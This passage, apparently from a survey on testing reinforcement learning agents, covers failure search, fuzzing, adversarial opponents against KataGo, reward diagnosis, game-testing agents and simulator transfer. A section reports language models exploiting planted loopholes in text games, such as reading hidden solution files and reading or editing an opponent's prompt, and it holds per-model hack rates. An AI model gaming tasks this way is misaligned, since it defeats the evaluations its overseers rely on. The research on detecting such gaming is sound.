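The guided search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The search times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training included, the guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

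A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. This often worked well on the humanoids, but one of them had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed from others.

The predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails. A search that concentrates on difficult starts sees too many failures, so the program gives each failure less weight:

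$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often its starting condition normally occurs, and $q(x_i)$ is how often the tester chose it. Suppose 1% of starts are on a slippery floor, where a robot falls 1% of the time, and it never falls elsewhere. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who picks slippery starts half the time picks them 50 times as often as they normally occur, so each fall counts as 1/50. In 10,000 episodes, the tester sees about 50 falls, which count as one. A random test of the same size would produce one fall on average, and often none. Accelerated road testing uses the same reweighting.

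Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with guided testing, instead of 510,000 with random testing, to estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three with 95% reliability. They also compared 50 saved humanoid policies. Random testing couldn't distinguish between 36 of them, because none of those 36 had failed by the end of the evaluation. Choosing by the guided estimate gave a policy more than three times as reliable as choosing by random tests.

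The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. If the final version fails in a new way, the predictor may rate dangerous starting conditions as safe, and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. This can happen with reward hacking, since some exploits appear only once an agent is skilled enough to reach them.

### Fuzz testing of policies

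Fuzz testing, a standard way to find software bugs, feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies it to policies. The method needs a set of valid starting states, a check for crashes, and the states and return from each run. It makes small changes to a starting state and runs the policy from there. If the policy crashes, the method reports that starting state. Otherwise, it keeps the state for further changes if the return fell or the sequence of states was unlike earlier ones. Some agents that look for bugs in games similarly seek out unfamiliar places.

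In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found about 162 collisions by a driving policy in CARLA. After Pang and colleagues retrained an aircraft collision avoidance network on corrected versions of its failures, another 12-hour search found 29 crashes instead of 139. The network's average return from ordinary starting states stayed the same. Pang and colleagues did not compare the number of crashes with those from random tests over the same time.

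*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) added this comparison. It confirmed that MDPFuzz finds faults, but also found bugs in its code and differences between the code and the published method. It recommended leaving out the part that measures novelty.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Kang, You and colleagues compared an updated MDPFuzz, four other fuzzers and random tests, giving each 12 hours per task. The table shows the average number of crashes over five runs.

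| Task | Random tests | MDPFuzz | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 5,731 | 5,861 | 2% |
| Two-legged walker | 8,026 | 11,945 | 49% |
| Driving in CARLA | 157 | 291 | 85% |

On the first two tasks, random tests found more crashes than any of the other four fuzzers, largely because they need no extra computation and can run more episodes. The CARLA result varied widely between runs. The counts also exaggerate the number of separate problems, since two crashes count as different if their starting states or trajectories differ. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by behaviour, the crashes found by MDPFuzz fell into two groups and those found by random tests fell into about six.

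These gains are much smaller than Uesato and colleagues' 3,100-fold improvement. One likely reason is that the tested policies failed in 1% to 7% of random episodes, so random testing already turned up many failures.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested policies with lower failure rates and argue that return is a poor guide for finding their failures. In Cart Pole, every successful episode earns exactly 500, so a policy that barely keeps the pole up gets the same return as one that does so easily. A search that looks for falling returns therefore gets no guidance until the policy fails.

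Prior random testing (PRT) uses no rewards. For each setting, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest, such as the greatest initial tilt of the pole. The program then lists starting states that are spread out but weighted towards these values. It places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. If one setting runs from 0 to 1 and the program has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is near 1 and the one after that near 0.5. Values at the ends of a range come up early, so the program can relabel the range to put the hardest values there.

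| Task | Random failure rate | Random tests | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 0.23% | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.16% | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 0.06% | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.11% | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

The last three columns give the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 searches. PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. MDPFuzz was better only in Mountain Car, where the return falls with every extra step, so slow successes can guide the search toward failures. The MDPFuzz figures appear to leave out 2,000 preparatory runs.

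Neither kind of guidance works well for finding reward hacking. An agent that exploits its reward earns a high return, so a search for low returns leads away from the exploit. The boat that circled a lagoon, for example, scored higher than human players. PRT doesn't have this problem, but a loophole isn't necessarily where the task is hardest. In either case, the tester has to define failure by an outcome the agent wasn't trained on, such as not finishing the race.

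### Opponents trained to beat a fixed agent

A searcher can also control another player. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues took simulated robots that had learned two-player games by self-play, froze their policies, and trained new opponents to beat them. Each opponent's score depended only on whether it won, and it could affect the victim's observations only by acting in the game.

In one game, a humanoid had to run past an opponent to reach a finish line. A normal opponent stopped it in 47% of games. A new opponent, trained against this runner, stopped it in 86%. The new opponent never stood up but lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won nearly every game, so seeing the opponent was causing the falls. The new opponents had trained for less than 3% as many steps as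 the agents they were trained to beat. Retraining an agent against its new opponent protected it from that opponent, but another search found a different one that could beat it.

In 2023 Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues found such a weakness even in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo usually responded too late to save it. The adversary otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without help from a computer.

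In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. Each gave some protection against the known attack, so the team trained new adversaries against the repaired programs.

| Repair | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, trained from scratch | 78% |

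Testing a repair only against the failure that prompted it is therefore misleading. A designer who closes a loophole should run the whole search again on the new policy.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

The Go programs were trained on a reward for winning, which was exactly what their developers wanted, so a better reward would not have helped. In other cases the policy fails by doing what its reward favours, and more training will only make the failure more consistent.

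To tell these cases apart, a tester can make the smallest change to the bad trajectory that removes the failure, then compute the return of both versions. If the bad version earns more, the reward is at fault, but if the corrected one does, the agent has failed to learn or to generalise. Knox and colleagues' check for learnable loopholes uses the same idea.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for arriving, and loses 1 for every second of travel and 5 for leaving the path. Testers find that it sometimes drives through a flower bed. That route takes 40 seconds, while keeping to the path takes 50.

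| Penalty for leaving the path | Through the flowers | On the path | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Reward |
| 20 | 100 − 40 − 20 = 40 | 100 − 50 = 50 | Learning or generalisation |

With the smaller penalty, the robot earns more reward by driving through the flowers than by avoiding them, so the designer has to change the reward. With the larger penalty, the designer should look at training. If the robot also fails in situations it practised often, it probably needs more training or better exploration. If it fails only in unfamiliar situations, it needs more varied training.

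The comparison can mislead in several ways:

- **Luck.** A car that runs a red light without crashing may earn more on that trip, even if the habit lowers its average return. The tester should repeat both versions under many random conditions and compare the averages.
- **Discounting.** The returns must use the discount factor from training, which can shrink a late penalty until the bad trajectory comes out ahead.
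- **Simulator bugs.** If the bad trajectory earns more only because the robot can drive through a wall, the environment needs fixing.
- **Impossible corrections.** The corrected trajectory has to be one the agent could actually follow. Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same start. In CARLA, they tested Roach and used CaRL for this check.

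### Searching for environments that expose a wrong reward

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) search for flaws in the reward itself. A designer normally tunes a reward on a few environments and discovers later that it fails in others. Their program tries to find those environments early. It assumes only that the designer's reward probably leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer has looked at.

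Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer chose, $w^*$ the unknown true weights, and $\xi$ the best trajectory in environment $M$ under $\tilde w$. For a single environment, the program assumes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, R_{w^*}(\xi)\big),$$

where $R_{w^*}$ is the return under the true weights and $\beta$ reflects how careful the designer is. Weights that produce good behaviour are therefore more likely choices. From this, the program works backwards to a set of plausible true weights. It then picks the environment that should narrow down this set the most, shows it to the designer, and asks for revised weights.

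Suppose a car's reward includes a penalty for getting close to traffic cones. On an empty road, the car drives the same way whether the penalty's weight is 1 or 10, so the designer's choice between the two weights gives the program little information. If a cone partly blocks the lane, one weight may make the car squeeze past and the other may make it slow down, so the program can learn which behavior the designer wants by asking about this road.

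He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, using a reward with six weighted terms. They compared it with choosing environments at random and with choosing the hardest ones, where cars and cones were closest. With simulated designers, their method led to better driving in new environments than either alternative. It also led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the designers were 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The hardest environments were often repetitive, and earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with their difficulties. The method also found near misses that broke none of the seven rules used to count violations.

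Because the program computes the best trajectory for each reward, failures in these tests come from the reward, not from poor learning. But the program must solve a planning problem for every combination of plausible weights and candidate environment. For a reinforcement learning agent, each solution could require a separate training run, which He and Dragan consider impractical.

### When the searcher exploits its own score

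A failure searcher also maximises a score that someone wrote, so it can find failures that score well but are no use to the designer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), a searcher controlled pedestrians and sensor errors as a simulated car approached a crosswalk. In two of three scenarios, the most likely collision it found was the pedestrian's fault. In one of these, the pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Only the remaining scenario exposed a flaw in the driving software, which ignored people until they had stepped into the road.

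The searcher had met its objective, since any collision counted as a failure. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions the car is responsible for, which requires a formal definition of blame. Gran Turismo Sophy's designers found that such rules are hard to write without gaps. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

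PAIRED, a training method that Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids impossible tests in a different way. One network builds environments such as mazes, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The builder's score is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The builder therefore gets a high score for a maze that only the antagonist can solve, but zero for an impossible one, because both agents fail.

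But the antagonist is rewarded for the same difference, so it and the builder can in effect collude. Suppose the builder keeps producing one peculiar kind of maze, which the antagonist learns to solve 90% of the time and the protagonist 20%. With a reward of 1 for success, the builder scores 0.7 on average, and training does little to push it toward other weaknesses. In PAIRED the protagonist keeps learning, so it may catch up, which would lower the builder's score and push it toward other mazes. A finished policy no longer learns, so a tester who used the same score on one could get thousands of versions of the same maze.

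The separately trained policy in Kang and colleagues' check is harder to exploit in this way because it doesn't learn alongside the searcher. But if it and the tested policy learned from similar rewards and share a bad habit, the check will discard a real failure as unavoidable.

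## Exploring agents and planted loopholes in game testing

Game studios use learning agents to find faults in the game itself before players do, whereas a failure search looks for situations that one finished policy handles badly. A hole in a wall or a shortcut past half a level could ruin an ordinary training run, but these studios want their agents to find such faults. Designers therefore often reward the agents for reaching new places or new game states, sometimes alongside a reward for winning.

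### Playing well enough to reach the bugs

*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) began with a study of 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games. Testers miss some bugs because they play too badly to reach them, and others because they only try to win. For example, a strategy game might show wrong numbers after a player tears down all their own towers, which an agent trained to win has no incentive to do. Wuji therefore combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm to produce agents that both make progress and explore.

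An agent also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding whether something it triggered is a bug. A crash is easy to recognise, but an agent can encounter a subtler bug, such as a sword that does slightly too little damage, many times without reporting it. Zheng and colleagues based four oracles on the bugs they had studied. In the commercial games, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

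Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts trained agents to reach goals in small test levels (*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Each agent received a reward for moving towards the goal and an equal penalty for moving away. In one level, the team had removed a wall's collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. The agents learned to walk through the wall because it was a shortcut. Scripted agents never did, because they followed a precomputed map of walkable routes. In another level, the team marked where agents were when their time ran out, which revealed all five spots where a player could get stuck.

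The agents performed about 30,000 actions a second, which Bergdahl and colleagues equate to 3,000 human players. Early in training they spread out over the whole level, but by the end nearly all of them took the same efficient route. An agent with a goal is therefore good at finding shortcuts, but it gradually stops visiting places that aren't on the way.

### Rewarding coverage

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the goal and rewarded only novelty. Their program keeps a list of visited points. If an agent is more than 5 metres from all of them, its position becomes a new point. Otherwise, the program adds one visit to the nearest point. The reward for reaching point $i$, after $N_i$ visits, is

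$$R = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{N_i}{500}\right).$$

The first visit earns almost 0.5, the 250th earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing. Because novelty depends only on position, animated water and flowers can't trap these agents as they trapped the one in Pokémon Red. But the agents also earn no novelty reward for trying unusual conversations or combinations of items, so they would find bugs that depend on those only by accident.

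The test map was 500 metres square, with climbable walls, elevators and long series of jumps. The team ran 320 agents at once, all training one shared policy. Each episode lasted a minute and began at a point that some agent had already reached, usually a rarely visited one, so agents could explore beyond a hard climb without repeating it. The agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random reached only the easy areas, even with the same restarts.

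To turn this exploration into bug reports, the designers drew a boundary around the playable area, and the program saved an agent's route whenever the agent crossed the boundary at a new place. The program also counted how many episodes ended in each place and mapped which points connect to which. The agents found faults the team had planted and others it hadn't known about.

| What happened | Cause | Planted? |
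|---|---|---|
| Agents walked out through a wall | Missing collision box | Yes |
| Agents flew out of the map | The physics engine threw them upwards when they got wedged between two objects | No |
| Agents reached a platform without using the elevator | They could climb the slope at one corner | No |
| Agents froze in place | Surfaces that trap the player | Yes |
| Agents got stuck between two platforms | A gap they could fall into | No |

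Designers still had to review the routes and decide which were faults. Several agents can also share the exploring. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* that a group of cooperating agents covered more of a 3D game than a single agent did, and in less time.

### Finding more than one exploit

Reinforcement learning tends to settle on one best solution, which is a drawback for a studio that wants a list of exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26. Their agent played an attacker and earned a reward for each goal, plus shaping rewards for bringing the puck closer and for taking promising shots. In 20 separate runs, it learned only two tricks, a snapshot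 from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven.

The RAID method trains agents one after another and gives no reward for tricks that earlier agents found. A goal earns no reward if the agent used the same type of shot as an earlier trick and took it within 2 metres of that trick's average position. A search with 30 agents took 48 hours. Each of the first ten agents found a trick that scored more than 10% of the time, but 11 of the next 20 did not. When the researchers showed their first results to the game's developers, six of the tricks matched exploits that human testers had already found.

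RAID's own rules had loopholes too. At first, the program recorded a trick only when the agent took a shot, but some agents learned to score without shooting. Another agent used two spots, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around their average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for similar shots.

People have to decide which tricks are exploits and which are just good hockey. They also have to test each repair by imitating the old trick themselves. A new search may miss an exploit that still works, since two searches of the same unrepaired game found partly different tricks. Rerunning the old agent is also unreliable, because any small change in the goalkeeper's movements can make the agent fail even if the exploit remains.

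### Checking a simulator before training

Designers can use the same kind of exploration to check a simulator before they train an agent for its real task:

1. List states that should be impossible, such as a robot's foot below the floor, its body inside a wall, or a speed its motors can't produce.
2. Reward agents for coverage, and save the trajectory whenever one of them reaches a listed state.
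3. Watch the trajectory, find the cause and patch it.
4. Repeat the old exploit by hand to make sure it no longer works, then explore again.

Gordillo and colleagues went through this cycle with their map. They closed the gap that had launched agents into the sky. They also changed the slopes at the climbable corner, and afterwards the only route to the platform was the elevator.

An exploring agent can find a loophole even if using it wouldn't earn any task reward, so designers can fix it before they settle on a reward. A boundary check could have recorded the StarCraft units leaving the area where the agents controlled them. A check for agents moving themselves without touching the floor would have flagged box surfing in hide-and-seek, if an exploring agent had found it.

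The method requires someone to think of the impossible states in advance, and coverage is harder to define for a robot with dozens of joints than for a game character on a map. The game studies also didn't train agents in the repaired environments, so they don't measure how much reward hacking the method prevents.

### Language models as testers

Most of the agents described so far have to train on each new game and can't read a quest description. A language model can follow written instructions without training on the game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents TITAN, a tester for large online role-playing games. TITAN gives GPT-4o a short summary of the game state and suggests about five sensible actions. After 20 actions without progress, it asks the model to work out what went wrong. Its oracles report crashes, stalled tasks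 and unusually slow actions.

The team chose 20 tasks from two commercial games, with bugs that the developers had already recorded. They compared TITAN with Wuji, with a simpler GPT-4o agent and with three professional testers who were new to the games. The table shows the bugs each found in the first game. (For the second game, the paper gives contradictory counts.)

| Type of bug | TITAN | Simpler GPT-4o agent | Wuji | People |
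|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Hang | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across both games, the professional testers finished every task but visited only about 34% of the game states. TITAN finished 95% of the tasks and visited 73% of the states. It also found four new bugs. In one, a missing file had stopped the collision data from loading, so characters could pass through walls and floors. In another, a quest that required six kills sometimes ended after five. TITAN saves its reports for people to review, and about 30% of its alarms were false.

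In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe Buddy, a tester that Riot Games built from a standard language model and coding tools. They tried it on an unpublished role-playing game, so the model couldn't have read a walkthrough. Told only to win, Buddy played for more than 45 minutes and completed the main quest. The median cost was $0.69 per run, though these runs skipped combat. When something looks wrong, Buddy files a ticket with the expected behavior, the observed behavior and evidence from the game engine.

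After a successful run, a second language model turns the record into a script that can repeat the quest on later versions of the game using few resources. The script checks whether the quest still works but doesn't check whether an exploit has been removed. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (2026) instead converts quest documents into sequences of actions to try.

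Buddy moves with commands such as "go to this place" instead of steering with a controller, so it will probably find fewer holes in walls than the agents at Electronic Arts, which could push against any surface from any angle.

Language models also miss many bugs. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, had AI agents build 30 games with 124 bugs, which three professional testers verified. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 (48%). Stronger models have come out since. But the list of bugs came from an AI tester's reports, so it probably leaves out many bugs that language models tend to overlook. The score also doesn't account for false reports.

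### Loopholes planted on purpose

In all of these tests, someone has to judge whether a reported behaviour is really an exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting the exploits themselves. They took 21 text games, including Wordle, sudoku and several negotiations, and gave the language model playing them access to a mock file system. It contained four kinds of loophole:

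- **Hidden solution.** A file contains the answer to the puzzle.
- **Logical bug.** The game's code, which the player can read, has a flaw. In Wordle, for example, the game fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word.
- **Reading the opponent's prompt.** In two-player games, a file reveals the other player's private instructions.
- **Editing the opponent's prompt.** The game shows the opponent whatever the player writes in a certain file.

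Every action passes through a program that is programmed with the loopholes' locations, so it can record with certainty when a model uses one. The team tested 12 models, with five runs of three games each in every environment. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model used a loophole at least once. The table shows the rates for five models and the average for all 12.

| Model | Hidden solution | Logical bug | Read prompt | Edit prompt | Mean |
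|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Average of 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

In further experiments with up to five models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder, such as when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Forbidding hacks in the prompt reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier ones, those that hacked once almost always did so again.

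The test shows for certain whether a model opened the solution file, but less clearly whether it meant to cheat. Opening the file counts as a hack even if the model was only looking around, and the standard instructions didn't forbid reading other files. The hack rate also depends on how hard a model searches. Two models read the Wordle solution every time the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to find it themselves.

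### Do planted loopholes predict unknown ones?

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's hack rate in one setting does not predict its rate in another. Their published figures support this. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the rates for hidden solutions and logical bugs is 0.01, and between hidden solutions and reading the opponent's prompt it is 0.18. Each rate comes from only a few dozen runs, so noise weakens the correlations. Still, if a model's rate on one planted loophole predicts so little about its rate on another in the same file system, a low rate is poor evidence that the model will not exploit unknown loopholes.

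The effect of difficulty may generalize better, since it appeared in most of the models and games tested. It also fits the earlier finding that language models went back to hacking when proper solutions earned too little reward.

An agent that learns a game or a robot task from scratch has no general habit of cheating before training, and it learns whatever earns reward in its environment. A planted loophole therefore measures whether the agent can find and use that kind of hole, rather than whether it tends to cheat. The test with a wall that had no collision mesh showed that the agents at Electronic Arts could do this, but not whether they would find a hole that required a more complicated sequence of moves.

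Planted loopholes can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose exploring agents find eight of ten planted loopholes and four real ones. If they found 80% of the real loopholes too, there were five real ones in total and one is left. This assumes that real loopholes are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because designers can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Planted loopholes are more dependable for testing a monitor, because the designer knows exactly when an agent used each one and can count how many of those cases the monitor missed.

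## Tests in a second simulator, on hardware and on roads

A policy trained in simulation has only had to work under one simulator's physics. The robot vacuum cleaner that reaches its dock by driving through a hole in the collision code has a perfect reward and a perfect docking rate, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the fault. In a second simulator with a solid wall, the robot pushes against the wall and both figures drop to zero. Changing simulators doesn't expose the robot that shuffles back and forth for progress rewards, because it earns the same high reward in any simulator, and would in a real flat too.

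Changing the simulator therefore exposes gaps in the environment, but a policy that learned to exploit a flaw in the reward function will still do so in the new simulator. To tell the two problems apart, testers need to record both the training reward and the task outcome after the change.

| Reward after the move | Task outcome after the move | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fails | The reward function is flawed |
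| Low | Fails | The policy depended on the old simulator |
| High | Succeeds | This test found no fault |

A policy may depend on its original simulator because it adapted to slightly inaccurate friction, not because it exploited a bug. Someone has to watch it in that simulator to see whether it was doing anything physically impossible.

### How physics engines handle contact

A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates how objects move and collide. It advances in steps of a few milliseconds, so two solid objects can overlap at the end of a step, and the engine has to push them apart. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, compared how two widely used engines do this. MuJoCo removes an overlap gradually over several steps, while PhysX removes it within one step, up to a maximum speed the user can set.

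Researchers placed a simulated can in a basket, without a robot, at 300 positions close to one that had already caused a problem. The table shows how often the physics engine threw the can.

| Engine and setting | Positions where it threw the can | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark's settings | 91% | 155 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 3.7 cm |
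| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, faster separation | 42% | 3.8 cm |

In the benchmark, a robot often placed the can correctly, but PhysX then threw it out of the basket and the episode counted as a failure. The can and the basket wall weren't touching, but a fixed numerical threshold made PhysX mishandle small pieces of thin walls and calculate an overlap of about 2 centimetres. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of about 5 metres per second. With a smaller threshold, a robot model called LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts at five container tasks, up from 89.

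Contact errors can reward bad behaviour as well as penalise good behaviour. Zhou and colleagues flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes on another benchmark because an object seemed to travel with an open gripper. They checked 20 clips by eye, and in ten the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. An agent trained on this benchmark could learn to carry objects without gripping them, although the study looked only at policies that were already trained.

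Some simulators also let a robot's limbs pass through its own body. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports that one motion-imitation method's score fell from 0.87 to 0.75 when the researchers turned on collisions between the robot's own parts. If the second simulator also leaves out these collisions, the policy will transfer and the test won't reveal the problem.

### Moving a policy between simulators

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 recorded motions, then tested each policy in four simulators. An attempt failed if the robot's body parts were ever, on average, more than half a metre from their recorded positions. The table shows success rates.

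| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Every policy performed well in the simulator it was trained in and much worse in other simulators. Policies transferred poorly even between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which are both built on PhysX, so sharing a physics engine doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The results don't show which simulator is closest to reality.

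Other policies transfer far better. *UniLab* (2026) swapped policies between two engines, and success stayed at 100% for walking, dancing and a wall flip, dropping noticeably only for a shuttle run. But an episode counted as a success if it finished without early termination, so a robot told to walk could pass by standing still. Each engine also had its own reward shaping, so the researchers scored each policy with its original reward in both engines. Otherwise, a change in return could have come from the reward rather than the physics.

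The second simulator has flaws too. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a four-legged robot, fitted with an arm, whose feet slid in MuJoCo even when it stood still. The paper reports that changing a friction setting almost eliminated the slipping and reduced the error in the robot's speed, but only by giving the feet unrealistic grip. If testers adjust the second simulator until the policy works, running the policy there is no longer a test.

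### Randomising friction, mass and delay

Designers can also vary the physics during training, a method called domain randomisation. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, used it to train a humanoid to stand up after a fall. They drew static friction from between 0.3 and 1.6, varied the robot's mass distribution, and scaled its joint stiffness by up to 25% either way. They also delayed its commands by 10 to 40 milliseconds, choosing a new delay for each episode. The policy acts 50 times a second, so a command could take effect up to two decisions late.

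Randomisation lowers the average reward of a trick that works only under particular conditions. Suppose a way of sliding earns 10 when friction is above 1.2 and −5 otherwise, while a sound gait always earns 6. In a simulator with friction fixed at 1.3, sliding earns more. If friction varies evenly between 0.3 and 1.6, it is above 1.2 only 31% of the time, so sliding earns about −0.4 on average and the sound gait is better. Randomising friction does not remove exploits that don't depend on it, such as going through a hole in a wall.

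Randomising a simulator's physics parameters also leaves its method of handling contact unchanged. On one motion, Lei and colleagues found that policies trained with randomised physics in a single simulator succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while a policy trained in three simulators at once always succeeded. Across all 14 motions, the three-simulator policy had a 56.4% success rate in MuJoCo, which it had never trained in. That was far above the 3.6% for training in Isaac Sim alone, but only slightly above the 50% for Isaac Gym alone.

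Running three simulators in parallel took 5.0 seconds per training iteration, compared with 4.7 for the slowest one alone. Training in them one after another worked less well, because the policy partly forgot what it had learned earlier. Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single simulator. The proof assumes that some mixture of the simulators is closer to reality than any one alone, and mixing won't help if they all get the same thing wrong.

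### When the simulator is a neural network

The Doom agent that learned to make fireballs fade had trained inside a neural network's predictions of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) explains that the agent could also read the network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for the agent to find movements that disrupted the predictions.

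The researchers made such exploits harder by adding randomness to the predictions, controlled by a setting called temperature. The score is the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. An agent acting at random survived 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
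| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents with nearly perfect scores in the learned simulator did no better than random play in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and what agents learned in it carried over. The researchers could find the best temperature only by testing agents in the real game.

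The same problem occurs with robots. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, studied a network that predicts how the four-legged robot ANYmal D will move. Singh trained policies inside the published network and three rebuilt versions, then tested them in MuJoCo. The policies trained in the rebuilt versions had predicted returns of 3.8 to 5.1 but fell in every test episode. The policy trained in the published network had a predicted return of only 2.1 and fell in 10% of episodes.

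The rebuilt networks were trained on about 8,000 recorded steps of walking that included no falls. They therefore predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, even for policies that always fell in MuJoCo. These policies also reached states far from the recorded ones, where the predictions were unreliable.

Singh then trained new networks on 6 million steps from MuJoCo, including noisy and random movement, but the policies still didn't walk. In one network, a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed the reward for walking, and the policy learned to end the episode after one step. Singh traced part of the failure to mistakes in training the networks, so more data might still help.

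Singh's results show that accurate predictions are not enough to make a network a good stand-in for MuJoCo. One of the new networks predicted MuJoCo's next 1, 8 and 100 steps better than the published network did. But when Singh ran a policy already known to walk inside each network, it fell in 39% of episodes in the more accurate one and in none in the published one. Across 19 versions, running the known policy ranked the networks well by how well policies trained in them later walked, while prediction error over one or eight steps ranked them partly in reverse. The check requires a policy that already works, and Singh tested it on only one robot, in simulation.

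### From two simulators to a physical robot

Poddar and colleagues tested their stand-up policy in two simulators and on a Unitree H1-2 humanoid. In Isaac Lab, where the policy was trained, the robot got up in 93.4% of 10,000 trials. In MuJoCo, it got up every time from five starting poses when no pushes were applied. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot's centre of mass stayed above 0.85 metres for at least a second with little vertical movement, so a brief bounce would not pass.

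In MuJoCo, the robot still recovered more than half the time from pushes of 200 newtons when it started from standing or squatting, but when it started from sitting or lying on its back, it recovered less than a quarter of the time once pushes exceeded 100 newtons.

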